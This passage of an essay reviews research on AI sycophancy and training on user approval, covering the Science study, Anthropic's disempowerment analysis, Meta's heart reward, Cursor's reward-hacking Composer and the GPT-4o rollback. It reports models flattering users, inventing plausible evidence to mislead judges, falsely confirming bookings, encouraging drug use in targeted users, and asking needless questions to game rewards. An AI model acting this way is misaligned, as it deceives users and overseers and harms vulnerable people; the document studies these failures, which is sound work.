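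A 2026 study in *Science* found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, on average, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. In a separate set of statements about harmful or irresponsible behaviour, the models endorsed the behaviour 47 percent of the time. The AP report describes one poster who had left rubbish hanging from a branch in a park that had no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the poster "commendable" for having looked for a bin. In an NPR story on KIOS, *AI's a suck up*, Cheng describes a user who had kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour for the fun of seeing them suffer. Some models objected, but others suggested that the user was setting a boundary.

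The Reddit test measures only how often the models were too lenient. Readers had judged every poster in it to be in the wrong, so it cannot measure how often the models would condemn someone the readers had cleared. For the more general advice questions, the main count covered only answers that explicitly took a side, about 900 of some 3,000 for a typical model. The pattern held when the researchers counted the remaining answers in other ways.

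The experiments matter more for understanding what ratings measure. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either backed them or blamed them. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to back them or to blame them. (The published study covers about 2,400 participants, and these figures come from the two experiments in the 2025 version.) The table shows how people whose AI backed them differed from people whose AI blamed them.

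| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

Friendliness did not explain the AI's effect on people's judgments. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that they had kept the content the same but made the delivery more neutral, and that "it made no difference". Participants were about as likely to call the affirming AI objective or fair as they were the other AI. So they gave higher ratings to an AI that the researchers had told to take their side, while thinking they were getting an outside view.

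How badly this reflects on ratings depends on the comparison. The researchers had instructed the other version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It is not very surprising that people prefer an AI that backs them to one that condemns them. The researchers didn't test a tactful answer that understood the user's anger and then asked how the other person might have seen things, which participants might have preferred. Nobody established who had been right in the 800 real conflicts, which the researchers had deliberately chosen to be ambiguous, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

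The experiments also do not show that participants acted against their considered preferences, since nobody asked them again after a week. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like sycophantic answers less once they recognize them as sycophantic. That would test whether the preference was a considered one, but they did not run the test. The experiments do show that people can give higher ratings to a one-sided answer that changes how they intend to treat others, and that this effect cannot be detected from the ratings.

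### How users rated real Claude conversations

Experimenters chose the AI's attitude in those studies. For unscripted conversations, the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which holds the ratings of its own users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They called this disempowerment. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models classified the conversations, which the researchers did not see.

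Serious cases were rare. The most common kind was the potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week of December 2025. In some of these, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution and treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of a plot. The assistant usually validated what the user already believed and seldom made something up.

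The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions. The pattern also held within each subject area, so it did not arise only because coders give a thumbs-down when a program crashes.

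The share of thumbs-up fell well below average when users had delegated a decision or a moral judgment and the conversation contained signs that it had gone wrong. Typically, these users had sent an AI-drafted message to a partner or relative and come back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". But when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, ratings stayed above average, and most of those users still held the belief.

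This contrast is more informative about ratings than the averages are. Someone who sent the message and lost the friend has a reason to give a low rating, but someone who has become convinced that the neighbours are spying has learned nothing that would lower theirs. Part of the contrast comes from the method, since the researchers identified bad actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who regret something will naturally rate it low. False beliefs were not selected this way, and the ratings failed to reveal them.

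These findings are limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer, and the users who leave ratings are not a random sample. The classifier also mistakenly flagged some conversations in which users ordered the AI to call *them* master.

A standard reward model that Anthropic tested did not reproduce the preference for disempowering answers found in users' raw ratings. The researchers wrote 360 requests that invited a disempowering answer, sampled 32 answers to each, and had the model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as randomly chosen answers, so using it to select answers did not reduce disempowerment either.

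### Meta's contrary evidence

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three collections of comparisons to test whether assistants learned to flatter because the people whose judgments trained them reward flattery. They found much less support for this explanation than the earlier work would predict. An AI grader extracted users' claims, judged whether each was valid, and scored every answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). The margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

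| Comparisons | Who judged | Chose the more agreeable | Answers tied | Chose the less agreeable | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

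Much of this agreement was deserved. When users made valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, larger than the overall figures. The margin for inappropriate agreement was only 2.3 points in Anthropic's data, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

But those small gaps are a little misleading, because in most pairs both answers had the fault or neither did, so those pairs can't show a preference. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, covers only pairs in which exactly one answer had the fault, and shows how often people chose that answer.

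| Comparisons | One answer wrongly agreed | One answer wrongly contradicted the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

When Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between an answer that flattered a mistake and one that didn't, they picked the flattering one somewhat more than half the time, in line with the 2023 analysis of the same collection. The answers also differed in other ways, such as length and fluency, and these figures don't separate out those effects. But even the annotators in Community Alignment did no better than chance, and a good judge of answers should do much better.

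The right-hand column is encouraging for users. About three times out of four, visitors to Chatbot Arena rejected answers that wrongly contradicted them. People often know when they are right, and an assistant trained on their choices would learn not to lecture them about things they understand better than it does.

Averages hide large differences between groups of judges. When the subject was moral or interpersonal and the user had got something wrong, the margin in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually judge answers to their own requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these voters pick what they personally like, while annotators in a study of values may take a more deliberate view.

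Community Alignment is not a gold standard, though. Three of the paper's authors also helped build it, and its near-zero average combines preferences in opposite directions. Among its US annotators, the margin was +10.1 when the user had a fact wrong and −14.2 when the user had a debatable view of themselves. The first figure is based on only about 125 choices.

Users' preferences also depended on how open they seemed to criticism, which the grader recorded. In Chatbot Arena, users who seemed open to it preferred less agreeable answers by 3.5 points when their claims were wrong, which suggests that some people mean it when they ask for honesty. But when their claims merely lacked evidence, such users preferred more agreeable answers by 13.8 points.

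These numbers depend on the accuracy of the grader, a Google model. It agreed with the majority view of three of the authors on 92 percent of 299 examples and with a panel of five experts on 93 percent of 99 others. Two other graders gave results in the same overall direction. An error rate of 7 or 8 percent is still large compared with a gap of 2 points. Random errors would make real differences look smaller, while errors shared by all AI graders, such as mistaking a polite hedge for a correction, could shift the results in either direction. The authors also acknowledge that their method does not extend to questions of advice, taste or values with no reference answer. That excludes much of what Cheng and colleagues studied, so the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

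Meta also has a commercial interest in the finding that human feedback is not mainly to blame, since it trains its own assistant on people's reactions. This is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the work, but a weak reason to dismiss it, because the paper's other two findings are awkward for AI companies, including Meta.

### Agreement that no user voted for

One of those findings concerns AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for attractive values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rules required it. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

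The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters under each rule, and again under a rule that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained for the attractive values agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of test cases, against 36.93 percent for their opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. Models trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.89 percent of cases, so the rules for the attractive values added about 2 points. The gap between opposites was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had picked those 20 because they seemed likely to cause trouble, whereas 20 values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

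The other finding is that personalisation, which means using stored facts or earlier conversations to fit answers to a user, can increase inappropriate agreement. The researchers gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, each written for an invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. A long technical conversation between the profile and the message cut the total increase to 2.42 points. The invented people had clearer and more uniform tastes than real ones, so the effect in everyday use is probably smaller.

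The three sets of figures do not show which causes of sycophancy matter most. The first describes people's choices, which nobody used to train a model for this study. The second comes from one small model, and the third from finished models that were given a profile. The second and third do show that an assistant can become more sycophantic without any reward from users. A chatbot's flattery alone is therefore poor evidence that its users wanted it.

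### Where ratings can be trusted

A rating can reflect only what the person knows when giving it. Ratings are therefore good evidence about things a user can check immediately, such as whether the formula works, whether the answer addressed the question, or whether the assistant wrongly contradicted them about their own job. The widow's rating may be the best evidence anyone could get of whether the reply comforted her, because that depends on how she felt.

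Ratings are of very little use for the question about the two medicines, however many a developer collects. Answering it requires a pharmacist or a source that the assistant can check.

Quarrels are the most awkward case. The user knows things about the sister and the funeral that no annotator could, but is also a party to the dispute. An outsider has no stake in it but knows much less. The swing from +23.4 to −2.3 on moral matters suggests that the choice of judges can determine whether an assistant learns to side with people who are wrong. Neither group of judges is obviously the right one. A developer that uses Chatbot Arena's voters measures something closer to approval, while one that deliberately uses outsiders may come closer to measuring the user's interests, as strangers see them.

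The timing of ratings may be the easiest thing to change. Most products ask for a rating directly beneath the answer, before the user has sent the message, taken the pill or shown the chapter to an editor. The Claude ratings suggest that some people would rate the answer differently afterwards, at least when the consequences are obvious. Sharma, McCain and colleagues recommend training that accounts for users' long-term outcomes and assistants that check in with users periodically. Developers would lose many ratings by asking later, since few people return to rate advice from last month, and later ratings would still miss bad advice that users never discover was wrong.

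## What training on approval does to a model

RLHF can turn a slight majority in the ratings into a fixed habit in the model, as the example of the warm and blunt answers in the first section showed. So a developer who trains on ratings that lean slightly towards flattery can't assume that the model will flatter only slightly. The effect premise, that training on users' reactions makes assistants serve them better, therefore needs its own tests.

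### How a narrow majority becomes a habit

Take a request in which the user has a fact wrong, and suppose the model can give only two answers. Answer A agrees with the user and answer C corrects them. Let *b* be the strictness of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, called β in the first section. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to the other brings no gain, so this quantity has to be the same for both answers:

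*r*(*y*) − *b* · ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

Setting the two values equal and rearranging gives the trained model's odds of agreeing:

π(A) / π(C) = [π₀(A) / π₀(C)] · e^(*g*/*b*)

Here *g* is the reward gap, *r*(A) − *r*(C).

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good. A reward model that matches their choices scores the agreeing answer higher by a gap *g* of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With *b* at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(*g*/*b*), or about 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time before training now agrees about 88 percent of the time. Raters preferred a correction 45 percent of the time, but the trained model gives one about 12 percent of the time.

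Dividing by *b* raises the raters' odds to the power 1/*b*, here the tenth power. With *b* at 1, the model would agree 55 percent of the time, as often as the raters did. With *b* at 0.05, it would agree 98 percent of the time. Likewise, if 55 percent of raters had preferred the correction, the model would give it 88 percent of the time. The result also depends on how the model behaved before training. A model that initially agreed with the mistake only 1 percent of the time would do so only about 7 percent of the time after the same training.

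### What a second reward can cancel

Developers rarely train on one reward alone. Suppose a reward based on annotators' judgments favours the correction, which gives agreement a gap of −0.3, while a reward based on users' thumbs favours agreement by 0.5. If the user signal has a share *w* of the total weight, the combined gap is

0.5*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.8*w* − 0.3

This is positive when *w* exceeds 37.5 percent, and training then favors flattery. The table shows how often the optimal model agrees with the mistake if it started out agreeing 50 percent of the time and *b* is 0.1.

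| Weight on the user signal | How often the model agrees |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 37.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 73% |

The user signal does harm at weights well below the one at which flattery outscores correction. At a weight of 30 percent, the correction still scores higher, but the model flatters seven times as often as it would without the signal. The annotators' reward protects against this only when it scores the replies differently. If it scores two replies about a family quarrel equally, a user signal with a weight of 10 percent makes the model give the agreeing reply 62 percent of the time instead of 50.

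The effect of a reward's weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If one reward's scores vary ten times as widely as another's, a weight of 10 percent still gives the first substantial influence.

### Testing reward models for the gap

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) extended the argument to real models, which have countless possible answers of very uneven quality. It proved that the change in how often a model agrees equals the covariance, across the starting model's answers, between agreeing and e^(*r*/*b*), divided by the average of e^(*r*/*b*). The model therefore agrees more often after training if e^(*r*/*b*) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

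Because the exponential is steep, the highest-scoring answers affect the result far more than typical ones. Suppose every correction scores 1.0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.8 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 1.8. Agreeing answers then average 0.9. Very light training would therefore make the model correct people slightly more often, but at a *b* of 0.1 it would agree more than 99 percent of the time, which a developer comparing only average scores would miss.

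Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's wrong belief. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic when the reward favoured agreement and more truthful when it favoured correction.

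Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest repair, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the two-answer example the penalty would be 0.20, the size of the gap. Detecting this agreement is the hard part, because the developer has to know which beliefs are false and a model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. They did not test the repair in training, and their theorems assume unlimited data and a perfect optimum.

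They also conjecture that feedback from people who rate answers to their own questions, as users do, will produce more sycophantic models than feedback from outsiders, because someone who holds a misconception tends to prefer the answer that repeats it. They did not test this either. The collections of comparisons described in the previous section support it only loosely. Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's visitors both judged answers to their own requests, but the crowdworkers leaned towards agreement on moral mistakes much less.

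### Sycophancy that was there already

If training on preferences were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three families of small open models whose makers had published a copy from each stage of training. It compared copies trained on example answers with copies that had then been trained on preference comparisons. The table gives sycophancy scores before and after the preference training.

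| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping a right answer when the user argues | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattering the user's self-image in advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before any preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion test, came from a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could check and used no human approval.

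These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' work, though they appear to refute it. If reward models favour correction on 60 to 70 percent of mistaken questions, average flattery across many questions can stay flat or fall while flattery grows on the rest. A model that already sides with the user 92 percent of the time also can't get much worse.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their evidence. Much of the example data came from leading commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so the open models may have picked up some of their sycophancy from that data. They also measured a pattern inside the models that they had linked to sycophancy. By that measure, the preferred answers leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three families. The example data did not lean consistently less, and there were between 7 and 43 times as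 many examples.

Another study shows that "sycophancy" may refer to two different faults. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models multiple-choice questions and measured how far a suggestion shifted the probability of each option and whether it changed the final choice. Every model trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But those models mostly kept their answers when a user replied only "Are you sure?" Every model with further training changed its answer after that reply more often than the text-prediction model it came from, regardless of how confident it had been.

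That further training included example answers as well as comparisons, so Yao and colleagues don't attribute the second fault to approval alone. Their result also differs from Yang and colleagues' finding that raw models abandoned right answers very often. But Yang and colleagues used a different test, a series of objections that escalated to arguments and citations. Raw models are also hard to grade because they often respond to conversation with garbled text.

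None of these open models learned from the reactions of people using a product. For that, the most detailed public record comes from Meta.

### Meta trains on hearts

Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a message to give it a heart. They do this for about 0.1 percent of the assistant's messages, whereas visitors to BlenderBot rated about 4.5 percent of its messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to distinguish 100,000 messages with hearts from 900,000 without. At a rate of 0.1 percent, collecting that many hearts takes around 100 million messages. They counted a missing heart as a negative example, although most users who don't leave one have presumably never thought about it.

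One reason for choosing hearts over thumbs was that users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the assistant. Among new users, one extra heart per ten messages on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up clicks was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down clicks with 7 percent lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on their first day, but it can't show that whatever earned the hearts also brought users back. Someone who likes chatting with an AI will probably give more hearts and also return.

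The reward model predicted hearts very well. Meta had tested ten earlier versions of its assistant on the public, and the average heart score of each version's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that version received. However, the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It gave high scores to warm, emotional messages and especially to farewells, since people often give a heart as they leave.

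Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one without the heart reward and two with it, at weights of 0.1 and 0.3. All three also had a helpfulness reward, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. Each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts, so no reward directly penalized unhelpful answers to the prompts used for the heart reward. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

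| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and 28 percent at the higher one. The smaller gain is less certain than the larger one. Its margin of error runs from under 1 percent to nearly 19 percent, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent dozens.

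Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent, but percentages of a reward score mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The formula for converting score gaps into choices is a better guide. With a gap of 0.25, annotators would choose the untouched model's answer over the heavily trained one's about 56 percent of the time. This is a modest loss across every kind of request, in exchange for about 280 more hearts per million answers.

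Most of the change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who wants company may well be better off with a warmer companion, so part of the increase could reflect a real benefit.

The goodbyes are harder to defend. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, and even the model trained with the lower weight used "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. Han and colleagues saw repeated farewells only at the higher weight. That version sometimes ended conversations unprompted, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and replied to gibberish with one farewell after another. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is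 reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that do not serve its purpose.

Nobody at Meta wanted an assistant that keeps saying goodbye. A company that rewarded long conversations would have trained the opposite fault, an assistant that avoids ending them. The farewells were easy to notice, but a false answer in a warm tone would have raised the same score without looking odd to anyone. Han and colleagues do not report testing whether the trained models' answers were still true.

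### Answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used tasks with known correct answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without being told which was which. The 35 judges of the reading questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run them. All the judges earned more for judging correctly.

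For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for code. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because they had found that people checking code mostly wrote a couple of simple tests.

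| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After training on judgments of similar arguments, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

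Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it invented was plausible and included statistics and quotations. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read, so the students relied on tests, and its faulty programs passed the three to five tests that a student typically wrote. This happened even though the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

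As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

This is the most direct experimental evidence against the effect premise, because it compares the same model before and after training and uses a measure other than approval. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger model can more often earn approval by being right. The judges also had only three minutes, though that is probably more than most people spend before they press a thumbs-up.

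### Learning which users to mislead

The models in Wen and colleagues' study had no information about the people judging them, so they could learn only tricks that worked on most judges. But a product's users tell the assistant about their jobs, habits and troubles, and it may store what they say. The formula for the optimal model applies separately to each request, including any information the assistant has about the person making it. If two kinds of user reward different answers and the model can tell them apart, training pushes it towards a different answer for each, so the majority's good judgment doesn't protect everyone else.

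In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama model and had a second language model play the user and rate the answers from 1 to 10. They used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. After each round of training, the new model talked with the simulated users again.

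The experiments used four settings. In the first, users described a destructive urge, such as returning to drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. In the second, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket or a table, the booking system failed without their seeing it, and they rated the chatbot badly if it admitted the failure. In the third, users were considering something harmful, such as gambling, and tended to give higher ratings if they went ahead and enjoyed it. In the fourth, users asked political questions and liked the chatbot to agree with them.

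Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, confirming bookings that did not exist, leaving out the dangers of gambling and endorsing extreme political views. The gambling result is closest to Russell's worry about recommendation algorithms, because the model raised its score by changing what the user did.

The researchers then repeated the first setting with only 2 percent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. Short profiles described those users as easily led and the rest as independent. The trained model gave sound advice to nearly everyone else and harmful encouragement to the 2 percent. It did so even when the profiles did not describe anyone as gullible, as long as they distinguished the two groups in some other way. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

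Two remedies helped less than the researchers had expected. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This hardly reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the settings about urges and politics the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

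The obvious objection is that the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so it is not very surprising that training produced it. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for a booking system always to fail or for harmful choices always to turn out well. They reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does, and that the 2 percent result requires only a small minority of real people to reward harmful answers. They also cite Wen and colleagues' results with real judges as support. Testing this on real people in distress would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

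The reply is convincing that such users exist, but less convincing that a model would learn to identify them in ordinary training. In the experiment, every simulated conversation got a score and the small group rated consistently, whereas Meta's users marked one message in a thousand. If 2 percent of those users are vulnerable, about one message in 50,000 both goes to a vulnerable user and gets marked, and some of those marks will reward good answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users may still collect enough of these marks. The experiment also dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger than the ones it used and better at working out whom they are talking to.

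### When the user can check the result

In most of these experiments, people or simulated users judged answers before learning how they turned out. Programmers working on their own code are better placed to judge, since they can run the code and keep using it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained two of its models on what programmers do with the models' output.

One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press a key to accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains that each suggestion displayed is either accepted or rejected. Programmers give this feedback as part of their work, without stopping to rate anything, so Cursor doesn't share Meta's problem of scarce ratings.

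The reward also covers silence. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Because Cursor's reward penalized bad suggestions, its model did best by making one only when it had at least a 25 percent chance of being useful. Meta's heart reward had no such penalty, since an annoying message and an adequate one both went without a heart. Cursor's training needed reactions to the current version of the model, so the company released a new version and gathered fresh data every hour and a half to two hours.

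The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited from fewer interruptions, which a reward for accepted suggestions alone would not have produced.

In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, a model that carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version every five hours, after checking it against a set of fixed coding tests. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

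Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which the model sent a broken command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to send broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, the reward penalised bad edits but not missing ones, so Composer put off risky edits by asking the programmer needless questions. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling steeply and changed the reward.

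Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish a job will complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports. That is plausible for tricks that get in the way of the work. Both of Composer's tricks did, and one showed up on a chart the company was already watching. A programmer who asks for a working function and gets a question instead can tell that something is wrong. But a reader persuaded by a false answer in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have had no reason to complain.

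Cursor's figures are also less independent of users' reactions than Wen and colleagues' answer key, because they measure whether programmers keep an edit and whether they complain. Cursor published no scores from its fixed tests to show that the code improved by any other standard. Still, code that a programmer has kept after running it is much better evidence than a heart on a message. The company expects the evidence to improve as Composer takes on jobs lasting hours, because programmers will respond less often but will be judging finished work. An edit with an undiscovered security hole will still register as approved if the programmer keeps it.

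## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. ChatGPT users who rate an answer at all mostly do so just after reading it, whereas programmers using Cursor had usually run the code before they kept or rejected it.

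OpenAI published two explanations, on April 29 and May 2. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the events in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on most of what happened, but not on how clearly OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before the launch.

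### How version HH won

GPT-4o had powered ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI kept updating the model's personality without always being able to describe the changes. In its August 2024 release notes, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the latest version, but that it could not yet explain how the answers differed because it was still researching how to measure this.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. The engineers chose the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

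OpenAI also gave HH what it calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk with a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

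In its May 2 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. This account and the Times's could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal finding. If the Times's sources are right, employees had identified the fault before the public saw it, and OpenAI's main failure was the decision to release the update.

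Four former US government technology officials asked in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) what OpenAI's internal messages show about its knowledge of the risk, and who authorised the release. Documents may eventually answer these questions. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on subjects including "model sycophancy" and user retention, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Lyn (2026), *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*.

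### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Its release note mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". By Saturday he had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively, and promised a fix, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

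Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Another proposed selling literal "shit on a stick", and according to VentureBeat (2025), the chatbot called the idea genius, described it as "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and suggested investing $30,000. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that it also reassured someone who claimed to have saved a toaster at the expense of three cows and two cats.

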